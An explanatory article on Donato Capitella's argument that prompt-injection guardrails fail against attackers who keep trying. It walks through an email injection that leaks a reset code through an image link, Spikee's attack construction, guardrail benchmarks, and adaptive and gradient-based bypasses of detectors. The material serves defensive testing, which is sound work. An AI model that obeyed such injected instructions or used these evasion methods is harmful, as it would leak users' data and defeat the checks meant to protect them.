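# Donato Capitella on the limits of prompt-injection guardrails

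## What are prompt-injection guardrails, and what does Capitella say about them?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The application passes the model text as data, such as an email, and the model obeys part of it as an instruction. A guardrail is a check outside the model that inspects its inputs or outputs and blocks what it judges unsafe. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta offer guardrails against prompt injection. Donato Capitella, who tests such applications for a living, argues that these guardrails will fail against an attacker who can keep trying, so an application must be safe even when its guardrail misses an attack.

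Capitella is a principal security consultant at Reversec, previously at WithSecure, and the lead developer of Spikee, an open-source tool for testing applications, models and guardrails against prompt injection. The programme entry for Capitella's 2026 talk at the BSides Luxembourg security conference, *Every Guardrail Everywhere All at Once*, lists more than 15 years in software engineering and offensive security (attacking systems with their owners' permission). Capitella also publishes research articles on the Reversec Labs blog and runs a technical YouTube channel. In a 2024 interview on the Practical AI podcast, *Threat modeling LLM apps*, Capitella recalled starting the channel as a diary of learning how language models work. Work on language-model security followed when clients started asking about it.

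### An email that steals a password-reset code

In *Spikee*, a tutorial that accompanied the tool's release in January 2025, Capitella attacks a small demonstration application called LLM WebMail. When the user clicks a button to summarize the inbox, the application joins the emails into one block of text, adds a request for a short summary in front, sends it all to a model and displays the reply.

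One email in the test mailbox contains a password-reset code. The attacker has no access to the mailbox but, like anyone, can send an email to it. The attacker sends an email instructing the model to add an image to the summary, with the reset code hidden in the image's web address. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends the code to the attacker's server. In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user places an instruction in material that the model reads on the user's behalf.

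Spikee tried 60 versions of the malicious email, and 19 worked, an attack success rate of 31.67%. Every version contained the same instruction, but they differed in the persuasive wording around it, which came in fifteen families, and in how the email separated the instruction from the surrounding text. Eight of the fifteen families worked at least once, but most families had between two and six attempts, far too few to rank them. One way of separating the instruction succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts and the other in 7 of 30.

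The 31.67% figure comes from a static test, using a list of attacks that Capitella wrote before the test began, and the application's published code has no guardrail. The figure therefore applies to an unprotected demonstration and doesn't predict the rate for a commercial mail service. Commercial products have had the same kind of flaw, though. WithSecure's *Generative AI security*, an overview of the company's research, describes a single email that made Google's Gemini Advanced mislead its user into revealing sensitive information, and untrusted code that made a JetBrains programming assistant leak confidential data.

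### Why the model mixes up data and instructions

Prompt injection resembles an older problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database behind the site runs it as a command. SQL injection has a reliable fix, the parameterised query, which guarantees that the database never interprets the user's text as a command.

Language models have no equivalent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. The request for a summary and the emails to be summarised arrive in one sequence, and nothing in the model marks the first as an instruction to follow and the second as text to summarise. Hull and Capitella gave the same explanation in an earlier WithSecure article, *Domain-specific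 prompt injection detection*, and Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* repeated it in August 2026.

Developers can train a model to give priority to the application's instructions, or mark untrusted text so that it stands out, which is called spotlighting. Both lower the odds of a successful attack without creating a boundary. The gains were uneven in the benchmarks on the tool's website, Reversec's *Spikee* (2025). Reversec ran a fixed set of 1,912 attack prompts from December 2024 against models of that period. GPT-4o followed the injected instruction in 57% of cases with no protection, in 69% with spotlighting alone, and in 29% with spotlighting and a system message, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 4% to zero with the same combination. Llama 3.3 70B stayed at about 90% in every configuration. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do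 much better on the same prompts. David C raises a separate doubt, that prompt injection may never have the complete fix that SQL injection has, because the technology itself does not distinguish instructions from data.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A jailbreak is a prompt that targets the model, getting it to break its own safety rules, for example by giving directions for making a weapon. Prompt injection targets the application and the people who use it. A model that refuses every dangerous question could still leak the reset code in the webmail attack, because putting an image in a summary breaks no obvious safety rule. The same persuasive phrasing can serve either purpose, and Spikee's files use the label "jailbreaks" for the wording that carries an injected instruction.

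The distinction matters to Capitella because it determines what a tester should test. Asked on Practical AI which language model was the most secure, Capitella compared the question to asking whether a knife is secure. A useful knife can always do harm, so it makes more sense to ask how it is used in the kitchen. For a language model, that means asking what data the application gives it, which tools it can operate, and what an attacker could gain from either.

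### How a guardrail reaches its decision

Guardrails can check a model's input, its output, or both. WithSecure's *LLM Applications Security Canvas*, a one-page diagram of recommended controls, includes both kinds. The input checks examine length, language and character set, block known prompt-injection patterns, and reject requests unrelated to the application's purpose. The output checks look for links, scripts, images and anything else the application has no reason to produce.

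In the webmail case, an input guardrail would examine the attacker's email before the model received it. An output guardrail would examine the summary and could remove the image even if no one had recognised the email as an attack. Capitella told Practical AI that output checks are the most important because the application displays or acts on the output.

Guardrails can inspect text in several ways. The simplest matches it against a list of forbidden phrases. Another converts the input into numbers that represent its meaning and measures how close they are to those of known attacks. A third asks a second language model to judge the text, though Capitella warned in the same interview that an attacker can use prompt injection on that model too. According to *PromptShield* (2025), dedicated detectors most commonly use a classifier, a model trained to label text as benign or as an attack. *Design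 Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) counts such filters among "system-level" defences, which add outside checks and controls without changing the model itself.

Hull and Capitella built a classifier of this kind, and their article explains how it works. Their sample application helps a recruiter choose among job applicants, and the attacker is an applicant whose CV contains an instruction to leak the other candidates' contact details. They further trained DistilBERT, a small language model well suited to sorting text into categories, on genuine CVs, prompt injections on their own, and CVs containing injections.

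The finished classifier splits a CV into tokens and computes two raw scores from them, *a* for "benign" and *b* for "attack". A standard formula, the softmax, turns the pair into a probability that the CV contains an attack:

p = e^b / (e^a + e^b)

The application then compares p with a threshold, which Hull and Capitella set at 0.95. It flags any CV that scores at or above the threshold and passes the rest to the model, so a CV that scores 0.94 gets through just as one that scores 0.01 does. For a CV to be flagged, its raw score *b* must exceed *a* by at least 2.94, the natural logarithm of 19. p reflects how closely the text resembles the attacks and the ordinary CVs in the training data, not the real-world chance that the CV is malicious.

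Recall is the share of attacks that a classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks. In the last round of training, Hull and Capitella's classifier had a recall of 77.5% and a precision of 86.1%, and it labeled 82.5% of samples correctly. Those figures fit a test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign samples, say 40 of each, in which the classifier flagged 31 attacks and 5 benign samples. The false positive rate would then be 5 in 40, or 12.5%. The article gives no separate figures for the 0.95 threshold.

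Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are, and in most applications they are rare. Suppose the same classifier, with the same recall and false positive rate, screened 100,000 job applications, 100 of which contained an attack. It would flag about 78 of the attacks along with nearly 12,500 honest applicants, and its precision would fall from 86% to less than 1%. Developers therefore set high thresholds, which flag fewer honest users but let more attacks through. Hull and Capitella chose 0.95 with this trade-off in mind, and in manual trials their classifier still flagged the harmless sentence "This is a test".

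### What Capitella claims

Capitella has recommended detection, while warning against relying on it, since before Spikee existed. Hull and Capitella called their classifier a useful tool but "not a silver bullet", and advised developers to treat the model as untrusted whatever the classifier reported. In the 2024 interview with Practical AI, Capitella guessed that detection would stop "80% of the attacks, maybe", an offhand estimate not based on measurement. Capitella's point was that a user who can keep trying will eventually get one of the remaining attacks through, so an operator who detects attempts without acting on them is "really doing nothing".

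Capitella stated the claim most exactly in the January 2025 tutorial, which says that guardrails against prompt injection and jailbreaks "are likely to fail" if attackers get the opportunity to use adaptive attacks. An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs or adjusts it for the particular defence, often by watching how the defence responds. The claim is about what a persistent attacker can achieve and doesn't cover how many ready-made attacks a guardrail will catch.

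Capitella supported this claim by citing five research papers and reporting success rates near 100% against leading language models. Judging by their titles, four of the papers are about attacks on the models' own safety training, and only one is about attacks on guardrails. Applying these results to guardrails in early 2025 was therefore partly an extrapolation, though a reasonable one, because many guardrails are themselves smaller language models.

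By July 2025, Reversec had published similar caveats on the Spikee website, including that "perfect prevention via alignment or input filtering is currently unrealistic", where alignment means training a model to refuse. Spikee could by then run dynamic attacks, which try successive variations of a prompt during the test. Most of these relied on random changes or fixed sequences, and Reversec warned that they might fall short of the adaptive attacks in the research literature. A system that passes a Spikee test may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Spikee has since moved closer to adaptive attacks. According to the documentation for version 0.9.4, Reversec Labs' *Spikee*, testers can write attacks that adjust to the target's responses.

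Capitella also spoke about guardrails at security conferences. The abstract for *Another Prompt Bites the Dust* (44CON, 2025), a talk on testing applications and bypassing guardrails with Spikee, refers to two years of work on companies' systems. The abstract for Capitella's talk at BSides Luxembourg on 8 May 2026 is blunter, stating that prompt-based guardrails "tend to fail under determined attackers". This sounds like a report from practice, whereas the earlier "likely to fail" was a forecast from the research literature, and the abstract presents the talk as experience from helping teams design and test guardrails. However, it gives no figures and doesn't define "prompt-based guardrails", which might include protective instructions in the prompt as well as separate filters.

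Capitella does not advise developers to do without guardrails, but he denies that a guardrail is enough. The same abstract concludes that developers must combine guardrails with controls in the application and with ways to detect and respond to attacks. The 2025 tutorial recommends checking inputs and outputs for prompt injection, and validating inputs is one of the four rules on WithSecure's canvas. David C similarly tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how their product reduces the risk.

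Framed this way, the claim is compatible with a guardrail scoring very well on a fixed list of known attacks. It would count against the claim if a guardrail withstood a patient attacker who targeted it specifically and could keep trying and learn from each refusal.

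## How well did guardrails detect known attacks in Capitella's tests?

Capitella's work produced two sets of detection scores, both from static tests. The older set is for the classifier that he and Benjamin Hull trained to screen CVs. The newer set is a table comparing four guardrails from other developers.

### A classifier that reads only CVs

Hull and Capitella trained their classifier on data from job applications rather than a general collection of prompt injections, because applications are what the recruitment tool would have to screen. They combined a public dataset of CVs with one of prompt injections so that the model would learn the features of an ordinary CV as well as those of an attack.

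Training ran for ten rounds, each a complete pass through the training data, and Hull and Capitella scored the classifier after every round. Recall ranged from 72.5% to 85%, and precision from 72% to 97%. All ten sets of scores fit a test of 40 attacks and 40 benign samples. If that was the test, the classifier caught 32 attacks with one false alarm after the first round, 34 with 13 false alarms after the second, and 34 with four after the third. These swings on the same data show that the classifier's performance had not stabilized, so a single round's scores are only a rough guide to it.

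The first-round version had higher recall, precision and accuracy (the share of all samples labeled correctly) than the final one. Hull and Capitella noticed accuracy slipping in the last round and suspected overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. They judged the performance acceptable, with room for improvement. They contradict themselves on false alarms, calling them a remaining problem but also taking the high precision as a sign that the rate is low. The final version wrongly flagged one honest applicant in eight, which would be a problem for a recruiter.

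The manual trials went better. The classifier recognised a blunt injection in French, German, Italian, Dutch and Japanese, although Hull and Capitella had trained it on English text. They suspected that the underlying language model had already learned which words correspond across languages. The classifier also caught injections pasted into extracts from CVs. Its false alarm on "This is a test" is less worrying because that sentence is nothing like a CV, and most properly formatted CVs passed. Hull and Capitella call this testing anecdotal and give no counts.

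Hull and Capitella's main reservation is that training can't cover every possible prompt, so they expect attackers who explore the possibilities to keep finding prompts that work. A simplified model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and room for 4,096 of them could receive 50,000^4,096 different full-length prompts, a number with more than 19,000 digits. That number alone doesn't show that guardrails will fail, because a classifier generalises from examples and doesn't need to see every prompt, just as a spam filter doesn't need to see every email. Their effectiveness depends on whether an attacker can find the prompts they miss, which neither the scores nor the manual trials tested.

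### How Spikee builds and scores a test

A classifier trained on CVs is of little use to a webmail service. Guardrails sold for general use have to handle whatever text an application receives, and Spikee can test them with attacks aimed at many kinds of application.

Spikee assembles each attack from three lists: ordinary documents such as emails, persuasive wording, and the instructions that the attacker wants the model to follow. By default it places the attack at the end of the document, though a tester can choose the beginning or the middle. Spikee can also wrap the result in a task, such as a request to summarise the document or answer a question about it.

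The guardrail test drew on a dataset from December 2024. Reversec sorted the dataset's wording into sixteen families, with labels such as "emergency", "academic" and "new-task". The instructions had five kinds of goal: leaking data through an image, planting a script in a web page, producing very long output that wastes computing resources, encoding text, and translating it.

When the target is a model or a whole application, Spikee searches the reply for a "canary", a string that should appear only if the attack worked. This check takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same reply, but it works only for goals that leave a recognisable trace. For other goals, such as eliciting harmful advice, current versions can use a second language model to judge the reply, according to Reversec's documentation for version 0.9.4, *Simple Prompt Injection Kit for Evaluation and Exploitation*.

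A guardrail tested alone only blocks or passes a prompt, so Spikee has no model reply to search and counts each pass as a success for the attacker. Reversec cautions that a prompt that gets past a guardrail would not necessarily work on the model behind it. Without protection, Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed only 4% of the December 2024 prompts, so it would probably have ignored most of the attacks that got past a guardrail.

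### The guardrail table

Reversec used version 0.1 of Spikee to run 238 malicious prompts and 30 benign documents through four guardrails. InjecGuard is a research model designed to reduce needless blocking. Reversec tested Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shields in its document mode and Amazon's AWS Bedrock Guardrails at the "High" setting. Meta's PromptGuard has two rows because it produces two attack labels.

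The percentages below are the published ones, and the last two columns convert them into counts.

| Guardrail | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | Attacks missed (of 238) | Benign documents flagged (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecGuard | 99.63% | 100% | 99.58% | 3.33% | 0 | 1 |
| Azure Prompt Shields (documents) | 90.67% | 91.18% | 98.19% | 13.33% | 21 | 4 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails (High) | 88.81% | 87.82% | 99.52% | 3.33% | 29 | 1 |
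| Meta PromptGuard (injection label, above 0.95) | 74.63% | 75.63% | 94.74% | 33.33% | 58 | 10 |
| Meta PromptGuard (jailbreak label, above 0.5) | 49.25% | 44.12% | 97.22% | 10% | 133 | 3 |

These results describe the versions that Reversec tested around the start of 2025. Amazon and Microsoft can change their hosted services at any time, so the results may not hold for current versions.

Accuracy is the least useful column because attacks made up 238 of the 268 items. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 88.81% for accuracy, the same as Amazon's guardrail, which let 29 of the 30 benign documents through. The imbalance also inflates precision, which would be 88.81% for the same filter. Recall and the false positive rate avoid this problem because each is calculated from only one group, the attacks or the benign documents.

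PromptGuard's jailbreak label is for explicit attempts to override a model's instructions, while its injection label covers any out-of-place instruction or text resembling a prompt. The injection label caught 75 more attacks and flagged seven more benign documents. Ordinary emails often contain instructions to colleagues, which may explain some of those false alarms. Reversec also set different thresholds for the two labels, 0.95 and 0.5, so the labels alone don't explain the difference between the two PromptGuard rows.

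The 238 prompts repeated much of the same wording. Reversec's breakdown of the dataset is consistent with 34 versions of the wording and seven instructions, so the test set was probably every pairing of the two (34 × 7 = 238). A guardrail that failed to recognise one wording could therefore miss up to seven prompts, or about three percentage points of recall. Microsoft's guardrail caught eight more attacks than Amazon's, which is too small a difference to rank them because a single wording could account for most of it. The gap between InjecGuard and PromptGuard's jailbreak label was 133 attacks, which is too large to dismiss in this way.

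InjecGuard's perfect recall may partly reflect its training data. Reversec built the dataset from common prompt-injection patterns, which a classifier trained on similar text would detect more easily. Nothing published with the table shows that this happened, but it is a known problem, and Reversec now offers testers a collection of jailbreak prompts chosen to avoid overlap with the training data of many common safety classifiers.

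### What 30 benign documents can show

With 30 benign documents, each false alarm adds 3.33 percentage points to the false positive rate. InjecGuard and Amazon's guardrail each made one error, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 17%. Microsoft's guardrail made four, which gives an interval of about 4% to 31%. These intervals overlap so much that the test can't show which of the three products has the lowest false positive rate. They are also valid only if the 30 documents are typical of what an application receives, which can't be guaranteed for every application.

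The uncertainty matters because, as with the CV classifier, even a modest false positive rate ruins precision when attacks are rare. The precision a guardrail achieves in service depends on its recall *r*, its false positive rate *f* and the share *m* of incoming documents that are malicious:

precision = (r × m) / (r × m + f × (1 − m))

If one document in 1,000 is malicious, Azure's measured rates of 0.9118 for *r* and 0.1333 for *f* give a precision of about 0.7%. In a batch of 100,000 documents, the guardrail would catch 91 of the 100 attacks but also flag about 13,300 harmless documents, so a reviewer would go through nearly 150 alerts for each real attack. The table shows a precision of 98.19% at the same two rates because attacks in the test set outnumbered benign documents by almost eight to one.

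At one attack per 1,000 documents, the other guardrails' measured rates give a precision of about 2.9% for InjecGuard, 2.6% for Amazon's guardrail and 0.2% for PromptGuard's injection label. All these figures are uncertain because the benign sample was small. Across the confidence interval for Azure's false positive rate, its precision would range from roughly 0.3% to 2.4%. Even at 2.4%, Azure would raise more than 40 alerts for every real attack it detected.

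A guardrail with Azure's recall would need a false positive rate below 0.1%, or fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 harmless documents, for half of its alerts to be real. To be 95% confident that a product meets this standard, a tester would need to run about 3,000 harmless documents without a false alarm, far more than 30.

The guardrails can still be useful. An application could respond to an alert with something milder than blocking, such as removing images from the summary, so that a false alarm would do little harm. False alarms are a bigger problem for an operator who wants to suspend users after repeated alerts, because at Azure's measured rate an honest user who sends 15 documents would set off two alerts on average.

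### Disguised and repeated attacks

The attacks in the table were undisguised. Spikee has "plugins" that can alter a prompt before a test with known tricks such as swapping letters for numbers, encoding the text or using invisible characters. According to its note on the table, Reversec used no evasion plugins or dynamic attacks for these benchmarks.

The 21 attacks that Microsoft's guardrail missed got through as written, without anyone adjusting them after a refusal, so the table is no evidence of adaptive bypass. InjecGuard missed none of the attacks, but this is equally weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who adjusted them.

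The results give some support to Capitella's warning about users who can keep trying. Someone who worked through all 238 prompts, with no skill or feedback, would have got 21 past Microsoft's guardrail and 29 past Amazon's. Only InjecGuard would have stopped them all. However, the missed prompts might not have fooled the model behind the guardrail.

Reversec sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in showing that guardrails need it. The table nevertheless includes results that don't serve that interest, with a perfect detection score for one guardrail and recall near 90% for two others. Version 0.2.2 of Spikee also included the seed files for the December 2024 attacks, so outsiders could repeat that half of the test.

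### No newer table

Alongside the table, Reversec said it planned to publish updated benchmarks with newer datasets and attack methods. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have published any for guardrails. Reversec's documentation for version 0.2.2 and the current version, 0.9.4, explains how to run such tests but includes no results. The 44CON abstract for Capitella's 2025 talk on bypassing guardrails has no figures either. Capitella also made a video, *Spikee #4 - Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, about two dynamic attacks. One varies the markers that separate untrusted text from the rest of the prompt, and the other randomly scrambles characters and capital letters. Reversec's website features the video but gives no success rates.

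A new round of testing could produce a fairer comparison than the old one. Reversec explains that Spikee runs a dynamic attack only on prompts that failed in their original form, and that its analysis separates the initial successes from those the dynamic attack added. One test could therefore give a static score of the same kind as those in the 2025 table and show how far it drops when the attacker keeps trying. The tool now includes an attack dataset from January 2026 and ready-made connections to the Amazon and Microsoft guardrails, but it still lacks suitable benign text. Reversec lists companion sets of harmless prompts for testing filters on harmful content and investment advice, but none for its cybersecurity attacks, so testers would have to collect ordinary documents separately to get a reliable false positive rate for prompt injection.

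## Why can an attacker who keeps trying get past a filter that scores well?

A detection classifier does not learn between vendor updates, so it normally classifies the same text the same way every time. To get past it, an attacker has to find a wording of the malicious instruction that the classifier allows. The attacker can try many wordings, because an instruction can be written as an order, a company policy, a footnote or a polite request, in any language the model understands.

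An attacker can learn from refusals by comparing a blocked message with a similar one that passed. The comparison shows which part the filter reacted to, so the attacker can change that part next time. The filter must also stop every version of the email that steals a password-reset code, while the attacker needs only one to get through.

High recall doesn't remove this advantage, because recall measures a filter against one particular list of attacks. InjecGuard caught all 238 attacks in Reversec's guardrail table. When Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it on eight other collections for *PIShield*, it missed 66% of attacks on average, ranging from none in one collection to nearly all in three. Nobody had adapted those attacks to InjecGuard. Zou and colleagues were presenting a rival detector, but that alone can't explain so wide a gap. F5's *Adversarial poetry and the efficacy of AI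 guardrails* reports a similar drop for Qwen3Guard-8B, a filter for harmful requests, from about 91% accuracy on public benchmarks to 33.8% on unfamiliar prompts.

### What 91% recall means over fifty tries

Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shields had a recall of 91.18% on Reversec's fixed list, so it missed 8.82% of the attacks. Suppose that each try were an independent draw with the same 8.82% chance of getting past the filter. The chance of at least one miss in *n* tries would be

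1 − 0.9118^n

which is about 60% for 10 tries and 99% for 50. On average, the first miss would come at around the eleventh try.

Getting past the filter is only part of the attack, since the altered text must still work on the model behind it, as Reversec warns. If the model obeys a share *q* of the texts that the filter passes, the chance of at least one working attack becomes

1 − (1 − 0.0882 × q)^n

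Reversec's older benchmarks give two values to try. Without added protection, GPT-4o followed 57% of the December 2024 prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 4%.

| Tries | At least one text passes the filter | At least one passes and GPT-4o obeys it | At least one passes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% | 3% |
| 50 | 99% | 92% | 16% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 97% |

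With the more resistant model, an attacker who tries fifty times has about a one in six chance of getting through, instead of near certainty. That is an improvement, but a script can make a thousand tries as easily as fifty if nothing stops it.

The formula also assumes that the filter and the model react to a text independently, which may not be true. If an attacker rewords an instruction until the filter takes it for ordinary text, the model could also treat it as ordinary text, in which case the attack fails. Much of the dispute about detectors is about how often that happens.

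### Why real tries are not independent

Similar prompts tend to get similar verdicts, so fifty light variations of one blocked email are closer to one try than to fifty. In that case, the calculation overstates the danger. But an attacker who learns from refusals can improve with each try, which the calculation doesn't account for. The attacker can also reuse a wording that gets through once, possibly against every other customer of the same product.

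Repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, succeeded more often than single attempts, but less often than the formula predicts. VentureBeat reported the figures from the system card, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, without additional safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6%, more than four times as high. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached that level by the eighth attempt and passed 99.9% by the 36th. The attacks probably varied in difficulty, with some working almost at once and others never.

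How much an attacker learns also depends on the application. Someone typing into a chatbot sees every refusal immediately. The sender of a malicious email doesn't see the summary the victim's mail service produces, and learns of a success only when the stolen code arrives. This makes indirect prompt injection harder to refine against a live victim. But the attacker can often practice first by opening an account with the same service or buying access to the same guardrail.

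### Static, dynamic and adaptive tests

On the Spikee website, Reversec distinguishes static, dynamic and adaptive attacks, which correspond to increasingly capable opponents. The guardrail table is based on a fixed list, which represents the weakest opponent. A dynamic attack varies a prompt that failed, and Reversec's worked examples allow 10 to 50 tries. An adaptive attack is tuned to its target and may use gradients, which are calculations from inside a model that indicate which changes to a text would push the model towards the wrong answer.

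Reversec admitted in July 2025 that its dynamic attacks might be weaker than those in research. Spikee has since gained attacks in which a second language model rewrites the prompt, and others that unfold over several turns of conversation. Researchers can still put far more effort into an attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that one standard gradient method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise a short piece of text.

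A low attack success rate therefore doesn't prove that an application is safe. If a tester runs 200 independent attacks from one source and all of them fail, the tester can be 95% confident that attacks from that source succeed less than 1.5% of the time, but knows little about attacks from anywhere else. As Capitella notes in his tutorial for Reversec, the success rate is still useful for comparing an application before and after a change.

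Sander Schulhoff, a co-author of *The Attacker Moves Second*, argues in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that fixed lists also make a guardrail look better than it is, because most of their prompts were written to fool other models rather than the guardrail under test.

### Attacks built to beat the filter

Two independent studies from 2025 tested guardrails against attackers who tried to evade them. In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) attacked six detection systems, including the Microsoft and Meta products in Reversec's table. They altered characters in the text, and separately used algorithms to find changes that would mislead a detector. Both methods evaded detection while keeping the attack usable, with success rates as high as 100% in the best cases. An attacker could also do better against a detector whose workings were hidden by using a model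 on their own computer to work out which words mattered most. An attacker who gets little feedback from the real target can therefore learn some of what they need without it.

Nasr and colleagues, a group of fourteen that includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported success rates near zero. Spotlighting, for example, let through as few as 1% of the static attacks in a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, but the researchers' adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

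Four of the twelve defences were detectors of the kind Capitella criticises. The adaptive search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously harmful, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged more harmless documents. Adding more detectors did not solve the problem.

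These attackers had advantages that a real one may lack. The search received each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, whereas a commercial service may reveal only that it blocked a message. Nasr and colleagues also assumed ample computing power because they were testing whether a defence could fail, not how much effort that would take, so their success rates don't show how many tries a typical criminal would need. However, they also ran a competition in which more than 500 people, with limited information and feedback, collectively beat every defence. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants, taken together, succeeded 100% of the time.

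Nasr and colleagues call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence, since they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Schulhoff is harsher and doubts that guardrails even discourage attackers.

An experiment from April 2026 suggests that the type of filter matters. According to Intelligibberish's *Every LLM Self-Defense Eventually Broke* (2026), Priyal Deep and colleagues tested nine defensive set-ups with 20,000 attacks from an attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but hard-coded filtering of the output survived. Such a filter looks for specified content in the reply, so rewording an attack helps only if it also changes the reply. Capitella's argument applies to filters that judge whether a text is malicious, not to every check on an application.

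### Two detectors that resisted adaptive attacks

Some researchers have reported detectors that withstand repeated attempts. DataSentinel asks a language model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, an instruction in the text has probably diverted it, and DataSentinel flags the text. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, trained this model to be easy to divert. To prepare it for attackers who adapt, they alternated between strengthening the attacks and retraining the model to catch them.

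DataSentinel missed at most 7% of existing attacks and raised almost no false alarms. It also remained highly effective against three adaptive attacks, even though Liu and colleagues assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector except the key. They acknowledged that it did worse when the attacker wanted the application to perform its usual task but get the answer wrong, for instance by labelling spam as legitimate.

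The result did not hold against a stronger attack. Nasr and colleagues took two tasks from Liu and colleagues' evaluation, judging the sentiment of a text and detecting spam, and made the model perform one when the application had asked for the other. The attack got past DataSentinel every time, and the model did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defence. The acknowledged weakness doesn't explain this failure, because the two tasks were different. Zou and colleagues, three of whom had worked on DataSentinel, later found that it also flagged every clean document in two collections of long texts and missed 38% and 44% of the attacks in two other collections.

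PIShield, Zou and colleagues' own detector, works differently. As a language model reads a text, a simple classifier examines the model's internal activity for signs that the text contains an instruction. It missed 1.4% of attacks on average and wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean texts. Zou and colleagues then attacked it with full knowledge of the detector and the model behind it, by searching for injected text that minimised

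ℓ₁ + λℓ₂, where ℓ₁ = −log(1 − h)

Here *h* is the probability PIShield assigns to the text being an attack, and ℓ₂ measures how far the model's reply is from the one the attacker wants. λ sets the balance between the two, which Zou and colleagues weighted equally. A low total means the text gets a low attack probability and still controls the model. PIShield missed only two of 400 attempts, 100 on each of four benchmarks.

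Zou and colleagues suggest that the two aims may conflict, because changes that make the model obey a text also make the text easier to recognise as an instruction. If so, the table of tries above is too pessimistic for a detector like PIShield, since the model would ignore most of the texts that got past the detector. Nasr and colleagues' results are evidence against a general rule, because their attacks got past several other detectors and still worked.

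The PIShield test was also limited. It used a single gradient-based method for 100 rounds, and Nasr and colleagues consider such methods unreliable against language models. They recommend other kinds of search, but they did not include PIShield among the twelve defences they tested, so their study neither confirms nor overturns its result. Zou and colleagues also warn that PIShield may flag legitimate instructions.

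### Does the argument hold for newer models?

Capitella first made the argument about models that are now old. Newer ones obey fewer injected instructions, so less harm results when a filter misses one. In a restricted coding environment, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without added safeguards. On the graphical interface, safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, so a persistent attacker still succeeded more often than not.

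Anthropic has released several more resistant models since. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Anthropic's small model improved too. Anthropic also now tests against tougher attackers. Another of its 2026 system cards has sections on adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws.

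These results concern the model. They mean that *q* has fallen, so an attacker needs more tries, but they don't show that the filter in front of the model has become harder to evade. They also come mostly from one company, and they rank models against each other, so an operator can't tell from them how often a patient attacker would succeed.

Repeated attempts still work against recent models, at least for jailbreaks. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises almost never worked, but the strongest adaptive search broke Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the requests, or about 900. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security organisation OWASP, told a conference in June 2026 that there is still no boundary between instructions and data (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains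 Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection evaluation, but adds that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) says the problem lies in text that users paste in themselves. An employee who copies a supplier's email into the chat could include a hidden instruction in their own message, and a filter that checks only web pages and attachments would miss it.

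## What does Capitella recommend besides filters?

Capitella recommends cutting off users who repeatedly trigger the filter, because an attacker can make fifty or a thousand attempts only if the application allows it. His other recommendations limit what an injection can do once it succeeds.

### Suspending users after repeated alerts

In his tutorial for Reversec, Capitella proposes temporarily suspending users who repeatedly submit suspicious prompts, much as many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords. The application counts each user's flagged prompts, tightens restrictions as the count rises, and suspends the user when it passes a threshold set by the operator. The operator also keeps detailed logs so that investigators can later work out what the user tried.

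Capitella told Practical AI that a company's security team won't see these attacks unless the application reports them, because only the application has the context. His example was a user who triggers four input checks within a minute. The application would act automatically, and an analyst could review the case afterwards.

Suppose an application suspends users at the third flag and its filter has the 91.18% recall that Reversec measured for Azure Prompt Shields. If tries are independent, as in the earlier calculation, the attacker gets nothing through only when the filter flags the first three in a row. The chance of at least one miss before suspension is

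1 − 0.9118^3 ≈ 0.24

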